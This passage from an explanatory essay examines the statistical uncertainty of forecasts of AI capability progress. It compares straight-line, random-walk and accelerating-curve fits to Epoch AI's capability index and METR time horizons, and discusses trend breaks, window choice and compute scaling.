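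Longer tasks should restore an upper limit to the estimates, but their working times will be harder to measure. Few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them, so the estimated lengths will depend more on guesses. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the relation between working time and difficulty for AI is close to a straight line over much of the old range, but may not stay that way for tasks that take weeks or months.

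### Errors that resampling cannot find

Resampling reuses the tasks and scores an analyst already has, so if all the tasks differ from real work in the same way, every resample will too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people who set the working times are a small, biased sample. METR itself lists several differences between its tasks and real work. Their effect on a forecast depends on whether they stay constant. If METR's testers are slower than typical professionals by a fixed factor of 1.25, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the slope is unaffected, and at 131 days per doubling the forecast date moves by about six weeks. A bias that grows with task length or over time changes the slope. METR staff have noted that most of the long tasks lack human timings, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort the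 apparent speed-up in 2025.

Training can inflate benchmark scores by a growing amount. AI companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best on tasks a computer can check. Benchmarks favour the same kind of task. METR conceded in its January note that it's hard to write automatically graded tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, because companies train on similar ones. If that training intensifies every year, benchmark scores will rise faster than usefulness, and the bootstrap intervals won't widen. Scores on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 46% of the time in October 2026 on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

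The models' scores also share errors that come from the choice of tasks. METR resamples separately for each model, although all models attempt much the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain some unusually easy long tasks, all the strong models score higher together. Comparisons between two models are therefore somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, and the level of the whole trend is less certain than it appears when the errors are treated as independent. Epoch AI re-estimates the entire index in each of its 500 versions, which preserves shared errors.

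Neither method tests the analyst's decisions about which models belong to the trend. Epoch AI classified every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except for seven it listed by hand, and every later model as reasoning. It calls this a simplification. The filter for record-setters also separates models more finely than the scores justify. It excludes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because they scored about one point below Claude Fable 5's record, although all three models' scores have intervals roughly six points wide.

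### Does capability have a natural scale?

Some critics consider these errors secondary to a deeper problem with the vertical axis. A second or a kilogram means the same thing everywhere on its scale, but no one has found such a unit for AI capability. Benchmark results mostly show which models are better than others, and the size of the gaps between them comes from the scoring formula. Epoch AI's formula uses the logistic S-curve because it is the conventional choice. A differently shaped curve would stretch some gaps and shrink others while leaving the order nearly the same. On this view, whether progress looks linear depends on the scoring formula as well as the models.

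On METR's measure, the time horizon rose from 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In hours, that is a bigger gain than all earlier progress in AI combined. It is also about 1.3 doublings, or five points on Epoch AI's index. All three descriptions are correct, but they give very different impressions of how remarkable Opus 4.6 was.

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better,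 and some of its horizons for models in the 2-to-15-minute range fell outside METR's 95% intervals. They don't dispute the trend, which looked almost identical when they plotted an abstract ability score instead of a horizon, but their analysis casts doubt on expressing that ability in minutes.

*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends checking the units before drawing conclusions from a trend, and tracking concrete milestones instead of combining them into one number.

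A forecast needs a fixed scale, but the scale doesn't have to be a natural one. Epoch AI's band for a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 runs from 166.2 to 176.4, and anyone can check whether the model's score falls inside it, as it should. Converting the index to another scale that keeps the models in the same order doesn't change the result, because the ends of the interval convert too and any score inside the band stays inside it.

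This defence is sound for judging an existing forecast, but the choice of axis still affects which forecast one makes. For example, a scale equal to e^(index/100) ranks all the models identically. A straight line on that scale that meets Epoch AI's line at both ends of the data becomes a curve when converted back into index points. Between September 2024 and June 2026 the curve and Epoch AI's line never differ by more than about 0.8 points, which is less than the scatter, so one can't tell from the 13 models which is right. In January 2027 they differ by only 1.2 points. By June 2029 the curve gives 194 points and the line 204.5, so the choice of axis changes the three-year forecast by more than twice the textbook margin of 4.8 points.

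The scale also has to stay fixed long enough for someone to check the forecast. Epoch AI adds benchmarks and re-estimates old scores, but the changes have been small so far. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, o3's score went from 146.8 to 147.1 and GPT-4's from 125.8 to 126.2. METR's scale has been less stable. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, though the model had not changed. A correction to the curve fit in March lowered it to 4 hours 53 minutes. Anyone who used the 228-task suite to forecast a 2027 horizon will need a rule for converting the forecast to the new suite, preferably written down before the results arrive.

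## Errors that accumulate

OpenAI's o1 landed 1.65 points above the fitted line in December 2024. Least squares treats this gap as a one-off, so the forecast has later models scattering around the same line. That makes sense if the gap came from measurement error, because a lucky benchmark result does nothing for later models. It makes less sense if o1 really was that good, because a company that finds a better training method uses it in later models too, so the gain should last. If the line were literally true, a period of slow progress would have to follow every breakthrough and cancel it out.

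### A random walk with drift

The usual alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each score builds on the previous one:

new score = previous score + μ × (years since the previous score) + shock

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly rate. Nothing pulls the score back towards an earlier path, so a shock shifts all later values by its full size. The forecast is the latest score plus μ times the number of years ahead, τ, and the variance of its error is

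σ²(τ + τ²/T)

where T is the length of the record in years and σ is the typical size of the shocks that build up over one year.

The σ²τ term comes from future shocks. Because the shocks are independent, they partly cancel and their variances add, so their typical total is only twice as large after four years as after one. This error would remain even if we knew the drift exactly.

The term σ²τ²/T comes from not knowing the drift exactly. The estimated drift has variance σ²/T, and an error in it shifts the forecast in proportion to the horizon τ, so the resulting variance grows with τ². This term exceeds σ²τ once the horizon is longer than the record, T.

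The estimated drift is the last score minus the first, divided by T, because the intermediate scores cancel out. Only a longer record makes this estimate more precise, so adding models within the same period doesn't help, although it does narrow the slope's interval in least squares.

The two models can estimate the same growth rate and still give very different intervals. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a page from a forecasting textbook, fits both kinds of trend to the number of foreign visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010. Both estimate growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, but the standard error of that estimate is 0.009 million with a fixed line and 0.039 million with accumulating shocks. According to the textbook, the wider intervals are safer for long forecasts because a fixed line assumes that the slope will never change.

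### The 13 models as a random walk

From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the frontier rose 25.84 points in 1.74 years, so the drift is 14.9 points a year. For each of the 12 steps between consecutive models, the residual is the actual gain minus the gain that the drift predicts. Squaring each residual, dividing each square by the step's length in years, adding up the results and dividing by 11 gives an estimate of σ² = 21.2, or σ = 4.6 points per square-root year.

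For 9 June 2029, three years after Claude Fable 5, the forecast is 162.5 + 3 × 14.9 = 207 points. The variance is 21.2 × (3 + 9/1.74) = 173, so the standard deviation is 13.2 points. Multiplying by 1.796, the same factor used for the straight line, gives a 90% interval of about ±24 points.

| Date | Random walk with drift | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 170.9 ± 7.1 | 170.0 ± 2.6 |
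| 9 June 2027 | 177.3 ± 10.4 | 176.1 ± 2.9 |
| 9 June 2028 | 192.2 ± 17.1 | 190.3 ± 3.8 |
| 9 June 2029 | 207.1 ± 23.6 | 204.5 ± 4.8 |

The two models use the same 13 scores, but the forecast interval for June 2029 is ±4 months on one and ±19 months on the other. Most of the extra width comes from the short record. The 90% interval for the drift runs from 8.6 to 21.1 points a year, and this uncertainty accounts for 63% of the forecast variance in June 2029. With the same σ and ten years of data, the forecast interval would shrink to about ±16 points.

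The random walk forecast also depends heavily on the newest score. A one-point error in Claude Fable 5's score moves the 2029 forecast by 2.7 points, because it changes both the starting point and the drift. The same error moves the straight-line forecast by 0.9 points.

### The record of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They used the logarithm of cost, as METR does with time horizons.

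For each technology they went back to every possible year, estimated the drift and the shocks from the latest six years of costs, and forecast the costs of later years as if they did not know them. This backtest produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Some technologies have much more erratic costs than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated size of that technology's shocks and pooled the results. For these scaled errors, the theory predicts an average square of

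(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes behind each forecast, in this case five. The fraction in front allows for estimating the shocks from so few changes. The prediction is 2.4 one year ahead, 20 after five years and 200 after twenty.

The real errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one deviation to resemble the next. If a technology's costs fell unusually fast one year, they tended to do so the next year too. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond added a fraction θ of each year's shock to the following year's change. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 horizons. It is equivalent to an autocorrelation of about 0.45 between consecutive changes, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means they are unrelated. With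 a long record, this correction makes the intervals almost 40% wider.

The value of θ is the weakest part of the result. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the errors, whereas estimates from the individual cost series averaged only about 0.25. Still, a single value had to fit twenty horizons, and it could easily have failed to do so.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how wide such intervals are. Although prices had fallen by about 10% a year over a 33-year record, the forecast still included a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

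Changing the variable on the horizontal axis does not remove the errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with those based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two kinds of forecast had errors in the same direction and of similar size.

### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI forecasts is that errors in technology forecasts grow with the horizon, and faster than the scatter around a fitted line would suggest. Farmer and Lafond found random-walk forecasts more accurate on average than those from a fitted line, especially at short horizons. Chatfield (1998) explains in *Prediction Intervals* that intervals tend to be too narrow because models usually fit old data better than they forecast new data.

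The size of the errors is harder to transfer to AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their sample therefore contains few trends that stopped, and nobody knows yet whether AI's trend will.

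AI's record is also much shorter. The cost series often had only 15 or 20 points, but they spanned 15 or 20 years, and there were 53 series to pool. The 13 AI models cover 21 months of a single trend. METR's time horizons, which now feed into the index, add little independent evidence.

Such a short record may make the trend look steadier than it is. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly shocks were about three quarters as large as the yearly rate of improvement. At that ratio, a trend of 14.9 points a year would have a σ of about 11, not 4.6. AI progress may really be steadier than progress in solar panels or DNA sequencing, or the 21 months may not include a slump.

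Finally, a technology's cost can rise from one year to the next, but the scores in a list of record-setting models can never fall. With a drift of 14.9 and a σ of 4.6, a random walk would fall about one time in nine over the average gap of 53 days. Keeping only record-setters removes every such fall, so a disappointing model is missing from the data instead of appearing as a low score. The formula ignores this, so its 90% interval for a new record-setter on 1 September 2026 extends down to 161.7 points, below the existing record of 162.5.

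### Testing which error model fits

If shocks persisted, neighbouring models would tend to miss the fitted line on the same side, making the misses autocorrelated. The autocorrelation over all 13 models is only 0.02, although the run of low scores from o3-pro to GPT-5.3 Codex seems to fit that pattern. This test is weak because least squares pulls the line towards the data, which hides part of any random walk.

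Once the drift is subtracted from the 12 gains between successive models, the remainders change sign 9 times out of a possible 11. In 12 flips of a fair coin, heads and tails would alternate at least that often only about 3% of the time. The autocorrelation between consecutive remainders is −0.57. A random walk would give a value near 0, whereas independent errors around a straight line would give −0.5, because a score that is too high makes the step up to it too large and the next step too small. With 12 steps, the standard error is about 0.3, so the estimate is close to the value expected for a straight line and about two standard errors from the value expected for a random walk.

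Measurement noise would produce this pattern. The clearest case is OpenAI's o3, which came out 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 2.4 points higher, when the drift predicts a gain of 0.65. That step accounts for 31% of the estimate of σ². Both scores have 90% intervals at least three points wide, so noise is a much more plausible explanation than the burst of real progress that the random-walk calculation assumes.

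The sign also matters for Farmer and Lafond's correction, which widened their intervals because consecutive changes in cost resembled each other. In the AI data consecutive changes offset each other, so the ±24 is already too wide and their correction would widen it further.

*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) uses simulated series of 100 periods to measure the effect of choosing the wrong method. When the series scattered around a straight line, the random-walk method gave a standard error for the growth rate that was ten times too large. When shocks accumulated, the straight-line method gave one that was twelve times too small.

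The same formulas are less wrong for the 13 models, but the errors are still serious. If the line is right, the random walk's estimate of the yearly rate has a true standard error of about 0.9 points, but the random-walk formula gives 3.5. If the random walk is right, the slope of the line has a true standard error of about 3.8 points, but least squares gives 0.63.

Another test compares errors at different horizons. If scores scatter around a fixed line, the typical error in the gain between two models is the same however far apart they are, but if scores follow a random walk, it grows with distance. After subtracting the drift, the gain between consecutive models is typically off by 1.5 points, and the gain across four releases by 1.8. A pure random walk would have raised the second figure to about 2.6, even allowing for the drift being estimated from the same data, so the growth is closer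 to what a fixed line would produce.

Results from longer records are often mixed. Clements and Hendry applied both methods to British national income from 1870 to 1993. The intervals from the fitted line were generally too narrow, and those from the random walk too wide. The simple line gave the least accurate forecasts up to 50 years ahead. The fitted trends did better beyond that, but few forecasts extended that far.

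The AI trend probably also mixes temporary measurement noise with real, lasting shocks. Noise of about 1.2 points per score is enough to explain all the variation in the 12 steps. But noise of 1 point combined with shocks of 2 points per square-root year would produce steps of the same size, with an autocorrelation of −0.39, which also fits the data. Shocks of that size would widen the straight line's interval for June 2029 from ±4.8 to about ±12 points, or ten months of progress either way.

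The data from the 13 models are not enough to tell whether such shocks exist, because over a typical gap of 53 days the shocks would add up to only 0.8 points, less than the noise of 1 point. Over three years they would add up to 3.5 points with the same noise, so they would be much easier to see in a record of several years.

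## A line, a curve or a break

The straight line and the random walk treat errors differently, but both assume that the average rate of progress stays constant. Every interval so far depends on that assumption. Fitting a different curve to the same scores gives a different forecast with its own interval, and neither interval accounts for the possibility that the other curve is right.

Adding a single term to the line for the 13 reasoning models shows how much this matters. The equation becomes

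y = a + bt + ct²

and least squares puts c at 1.3, so the yearly rate itself rises by about 2.6 points every year. The standard error of c is 1.2, so the scores are also compatible with no acceleration at all. The scatter around the curve is 1.15 points, against 1.16 for the line. In January 2027 the two are only 2.2 points apart. By June 2029 the line has reached 204.5 points and the curve 223, with a 90% interval of ±33 points instead of ±4.8. The line's interval is narrower because its formula fixes c at exactly zero, and 13 scores are too few to show whether that is right.

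### Eight curves on four measures

One way to choose among curves is to hide the latest data, fit each curve to the rest and see which best predicts the hidden data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures. Two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two itself. One was a mathematics index, which combined question-by-question results from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock version of an American school competition, using an S-curve formula like the ECI's. The other was built in much the same way from WeirdML scores, after correcting them for lucky guesses and for questions on which full marks are unattainable.

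Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | stays the same |
| Two lines | separate a and b for reasoning and non-reasoning models | differs between the two groups, and the level can jump |
| Line with an optional break | one line, or two segments if the data justify it | can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
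| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The time horizons are already logarithms, so an exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Epoch AI restricted the last five curves to constant or accelerating growth, so the comparison could not have favoured a gradual slowdown.

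Epoch AI tested the eight curves on the ECI with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted them to the models released up to June 2024, measured how far the predictions lay from the scores of later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. It scored the predictions over several horizons of up to a year, and decided in advance that six months would be the main test.

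On three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index), the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best and there was no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

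The two lines won only narrowly. Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily versions, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves qualified, and Epoch AI concluded it could not determine a precise growth rate. It calls this check approximate, not a formal statistical test.

Six months is also a short time for telling curves apart. The line and the quadratic for the 13 reasoning models differ by about two points after seven months, which is less than the error in many single scores, but by almost 19 points after three years. A curve can therefore do well on this test and still forecast 2029 poorly.

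The two-line model also relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI drew the boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models after seeing what reasoning models could do. Nobody could have fitted a reasoning line before December 2024, when o1 became the second reasoning model to set a record on the ECI. A forecaster that summer would have extended the old line. The two-line model describes the past well, but it can't predict a third line, and its forecast is the same as that of a single line through the reasoning models.

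### Four curves through METR's data

Moss ran a similar comparison on METR's results in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. METR estimates the horizons first and then fits a line to them, whereas Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together. Each task had its own difficulty, which depended on how long people take but could differ between tasks of the same length, and each model's ability had to lie on or near a curve over time. A line (steady doubling), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

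| Curve | One-month horizon at 50% success | 125-year horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The linear and quadratic forecasts differ by ten months for the one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for the 125-year one. Moss included the longer horizon because some forecasters use it as the threshold for an AI that could take over coding work.

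The line reaches one month in September 2028, a year later than METR's own doubling time implies. The gap arises mostly because the 2027 date uses a working month of 167 hours, while Moss probably used a calendar month of 730 hours. The doubling times themselves are close, at 4.3 months for Moss and 131 days for METR. At Moss's pace, reaching 167 hours in September 2028 would put the trend at about 45 minutes when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, but METR measured 320 minutes for that model. Reaching 730 hours on that date would put the trend at about three hours, which is more believable.

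The data also don't settle whether growth could be slowing. Moss's power law, which can bend either way, bent upwards, but an S-curve, which does slow down, fitted about as well. Moss's summary of the choice of curve is "Your priors rule here." Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. METR does not fit S-curves to its horizons because only the rising left-hand part exists so far, and small differences in the data there lead to very different ceilings.

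A METR researcher objected in the comments that Moss had used only the models in METR's newer data set. METR has results back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the researcher expected that only the line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models and found the four curves just as hard to tell apart. The older data did show a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that none of the smooth curves could follow well, which raises the possibility that no single curve is right.

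The other dispute was about the horizon at 80% success. Some tasks of a given length are much harder than others, and Moss argued that this makes the success rate on a randomly chosen task much lower than on an average one. By Moss's calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 has an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for average tasks but only about 5 minutes for random ones. METR's published figure is 42 minutes. The METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks together, so its figure should already be close to the one for random tasks. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that Moss had included tasks whose human working times are only estimates, and so had mistaken errors in those estimates for real differences in difficulty.

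Moss says that the choice of definition changes forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend without changing its slope. For the one-month horizon, that is true on the quadratic, where switching from average to random tasks delays the forecast date by 11 months, but on the line the delay is 20 months. The delay is shorter on the quadratic because models on a faster-growing curve make up the same loss sooner. For month-long tasks at 80% success, the choice of definition can therefore matter more than the choice between a line and a quadratic.

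### The break of 2024

A trend break is a date at which the yearly rate, the level of the trend or both change. To look for one, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected line segments to their record-setting models and estimated the date at which the segments meet as April 2024. The rate almost doubled, from 0.352 raw units a year before that date to 0.689 afterwards, or from roughly 8.4 to 16.4 index points a year.

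Epoch AI later ran the same kind of search on the index itself, trying 5,000 dates on 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and November 2025. The best break date was 8 April 2024, with the index rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the source of the 14-point rate, gave 6 and 14 points a year. The rates differ because the two analyses measured different things, not because AI progress had slowed.

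| Analysis | Models | Lines | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | record-setters since 2023 | connected | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to 2025 | 17 record-setters since December 2021 | connected | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning models | separate | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

Most of the difference in the later rate comes from whether the lines have to meet. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the September 2026 lines stood at 132.6 points for non-reasoning models and 137.3 for reasoning models, a jump of 4.7 points, or almost nine months of progress at the old rate. Connected lines can't include a jump, so the gap makes their later slope steeper. A separate line through the eight reasoning models in the earlier data set rises 13.5 points a year, two points less than the connected fit.

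The jump also explains why the connected fits put the break before the first reasoning models. The two September 2026 lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini, but that does not mean anything happened that month.

The earlier rate differs because the analyses cover different years and models. Epoch AI's first search included the winter of 2021–22, when the record rose from 104 to 119 points in just over three months, though scores from that time are very uncertain. The September 2026 analysis starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. It also includes non-reasoning models released after o1-mini, such as GPT-4.5, which were the best of their kind but didn't set overall records.

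Comparing ratios is safer than comparing rates. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, absolute slopes on the index mean nothing, but relative changes in slope show faster or slower progress. All three analyses also predate the switch to the Bayesian calculation on 4 November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). The three ratios lie between 1.85 and 2.2, so they agree much more closely than the rates do.

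The forecast depends on whether the 2024 gain was a jump or a faster rate. A jump happens once, but a line that counts it as part of the slope carries it into every future year. Using 15.5 instead of 14.2 points a year adds about four points to a three-year forecast, almost as much as the textbook margin of error for June 2029.

The break is fairly well established, but its date and size are not. When Epoch AI resampled its data, two segments beat a single line in about 80% of cases on BIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. That penalty is probably too light here, because searching thousands of possible break dates gives more room to fit noise than adding one ordinary parameter. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. That analysis did not compare the break with a smooth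 acceleration. When Epoch AI made the comparison in April 2026, several smooth curves were nearly as good.

METR's data show a similar pattern. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tested METR's record-setting models in the same way, repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of them, and found that two segments fitted better than one. A commenter warned that such break dates are rarely robust. In the distribution of dates published afterwards, half fell between February and early May 2024, but 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

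The uncertain date makes the cause hard to identify. That post gives step-by-step reasoning as the likeliest explanation, though it notes that several models without it lay on the faster trend. Commenters instead suggested reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which may have begun earlier and might explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at programming. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer arrived within the same few months as step-by-step reasoning. Which of these mattered most affects the forecast, because some can continue for longer than others.

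The index and METR's horizons are not independent evidence of the break. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that they are essentially the same plot with a transformed axis. If so, a flaw common to both could produce the same apparent acceleration in each.

METR's estimates also show that changing the tasks can make a break look larger. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the growth rate since 2023 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the enlarged suite. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore came from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The trend still sped up on the old tasks, where the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period and 109 days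 for models since 2024.

### How soon a break shows

The break of 2024 was more than a year old when Epoch AI published its first analysis. Ho and colleagues used simulations to find out how soon the next break would show up in the index. The capability of their simulated models rose by 0.55 raw units a year until the start of 2027, then two, four or eight times as fast. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of 30 invented benchmarks and calculated the index from those scores. Then they fitted two connected line segments to the frontier models and flagged a break if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

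With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Larger accelerations were hardly any faster to detect. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. This happens because the method searches for the best date for an acceleration, and in any noisy series some stretch will look steeper than the one before it. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would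 be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

It also narrowly missed the 2024 break, because the alarm required a ratio of 2 and the measured ratio was 1.95. A lower threshold would have caught this break but caused even more false alarms.

The 13 reasoning models contain a possible example. A line through the first seven, from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, rises 12.7 points a year, and a line through the last seven, from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, rises 18.3. The 90% intervals, 9.8 to 15.5 and 15.7 to 21.0, don't overlap. But GPT-5 Pro lies further below the overall line than any other model, so ending one window and starting the next with it flattens the first line and steepens the second. If the later window begins with GPT-5 instead, the rate is 16.7. Progress may well have sped up again in late 2025, but searching 13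 models for the most striking place to split them will usually turn up an apparent break.

Waiting for a new model to leave the forecast band detects a change in the trend more slowly but with fewer false alarms. If the true rate had doubled on 9 June 2026, new record-setting models would on average have risen above Epoch AI's 90% band after about five months. If the rate had halved, they would have fallen below the band after about six months, assuming developers released any. A slowdown would also lengthen the gaps between records, leaving fewer data points to show it.

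### Choosing the window

Most forecasters decide how far back the data should go without ever running a formal test for breaks. That choice amounts to a judgment about when the current trend began. With a short window, the estimate adapts quickly to a new rate but is imprecise, while a long window gives a precise estimate of a rate that may no longer apply.

Both effects are easy to calculate. If record-setting models arrive evenly, at r a year, and have a scatter of s, the standard error of a slope fitted over T years is about

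s × √(12 / (r × T³))

so halving the window makes the rate almost three times less certain. The cost of a long window comes from the way least squares weighs the data. A change of rate near the end of the window affects only a few points and hardly tilts the line. If the rate changed when a fraction f of the window remained, the new rate has a weight of only

3f² − 2f³

in the fitted slope. In a two-year window, a change six months ago gives f = 0.25 and a weight of 16%.

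The table below uses the scatter of the 13 reasoning models (1.16 points) and their average of 7.5 record-setters a year. Its last column shows the rate the fit would give, on average, if the true rate had doubled six months ago from 14 to 28 points a year.

| Window | Standard error if the rate is constant | Fitted rate after a recent doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 | 28 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 21 |
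| 2 years | 0.5 | 16 |
| 4 years | 0.2 | 15 |

If the rate has been constant, the four-year window is about twenty times as precise as the six-month one. After the doubling, the four-year window gives a rate 13 points too low, and its narrow standard error does not reflect this bias. The six-month window is right on average, but it contains only about four models, so chance alone could easily produce an estimate of 10 or 18 when the true rate is 14.

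METR's estimates show the same trade-off. The doubling time falls from 196 days to 131 and then 89 as the start of the window moves from 2019 to 2023 and then 2024, and the 95% interval for the 131-day estimate contains neither of the others. This is the pattern we would expect if progress has sped up, but the shortest window also has the fewest models, so its estimate is the most sensitive to one or two lucky releases.

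Ho and colleagues' data start in 2023 and include more than a year of the slower trend. Their rate of 0.55 units a year lies between the rates they found before the break (0.35) and after it (0.69). If the faster rate continues, their October 2028 forecast will be too low by about 0.4 units, or nine months of progress at 0.55 units a year. A similar forecast made in September 2024 would already have been slightly too low.

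When there is good evidence of a break, starting the fit there, as Epoch AI did in September 2026, is a reasonable compromise. This removes the old rate from the fit, but the interval for the slope still doesn't account for the choice of window. Reporting results from several windows at least lets readers see how much the forecast depends on that choice. For June 2029, fitting all 13 reasoning models gives 204.5 points and fitting the last seven gives 218.

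A forecaster who needs one interval can average the curves' probability distributions, as Epoch AI did with its 500 versions of the index. Giving equal weight to the line and the quadratic for the 13 models produces a 90% interval of about 197 to 248 points for June 2029, compared with 200 to 209 for the line alone. The combined range extends much further upwards because the quadratic's central forecast is higher and its interval is far wider.

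The weights are a judgment, and six months of held-out data can do little to improve them. Giving the quadratic a weight of one fifth instead of one half would lower the upper end to around 235 points. Both curves are also fitted to 21 months in which computing power grew fast, so no choice of weights can show what would happen if that growth slowed.

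## What a slowdown in computing power would do

Forecasting what happens when compute grows more slowly takes an equation that contains compute. Ho and colleagues offer a simple one:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here a model's capability is estimated as k times the natural logarithm of its training compute, plus b. The k term is the gain from training on more compute with the same methods, and b covers everything else, chiefly better algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that Meta trained with one recipe at several sizes, so the models in each family differ mainly in compute. The average k over three generations of Meta's Llama models is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 raw units, or 9 index points. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 raw units a year.

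Training compute has grown four to five times a year. At 4.5 times, its logarithm rises by 1.50 a year, and the two parts add up to the rate that Ho and colleagues fitted directly:

yearly rate = 0.168 × 1.50 + 0.30 = 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55

The match is almost automatic because b is a remainder. With a lower k, more of the same progress is counted in b, as the separate Llama families show.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly gain from compute | Total |
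|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The total barely changes, but compute's share of it ranges from a third to more than half. The uncertainty looks larger when the estimates are expressed as compute saved. The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 5, 4 or 20 a year, depending on the model family, and the intervals together range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, which is far above earlier estimates, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

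If compute growth changes, the forecast depends on k, and also on whether b would keep rising at the same pace.

### Algorithms that need experiments

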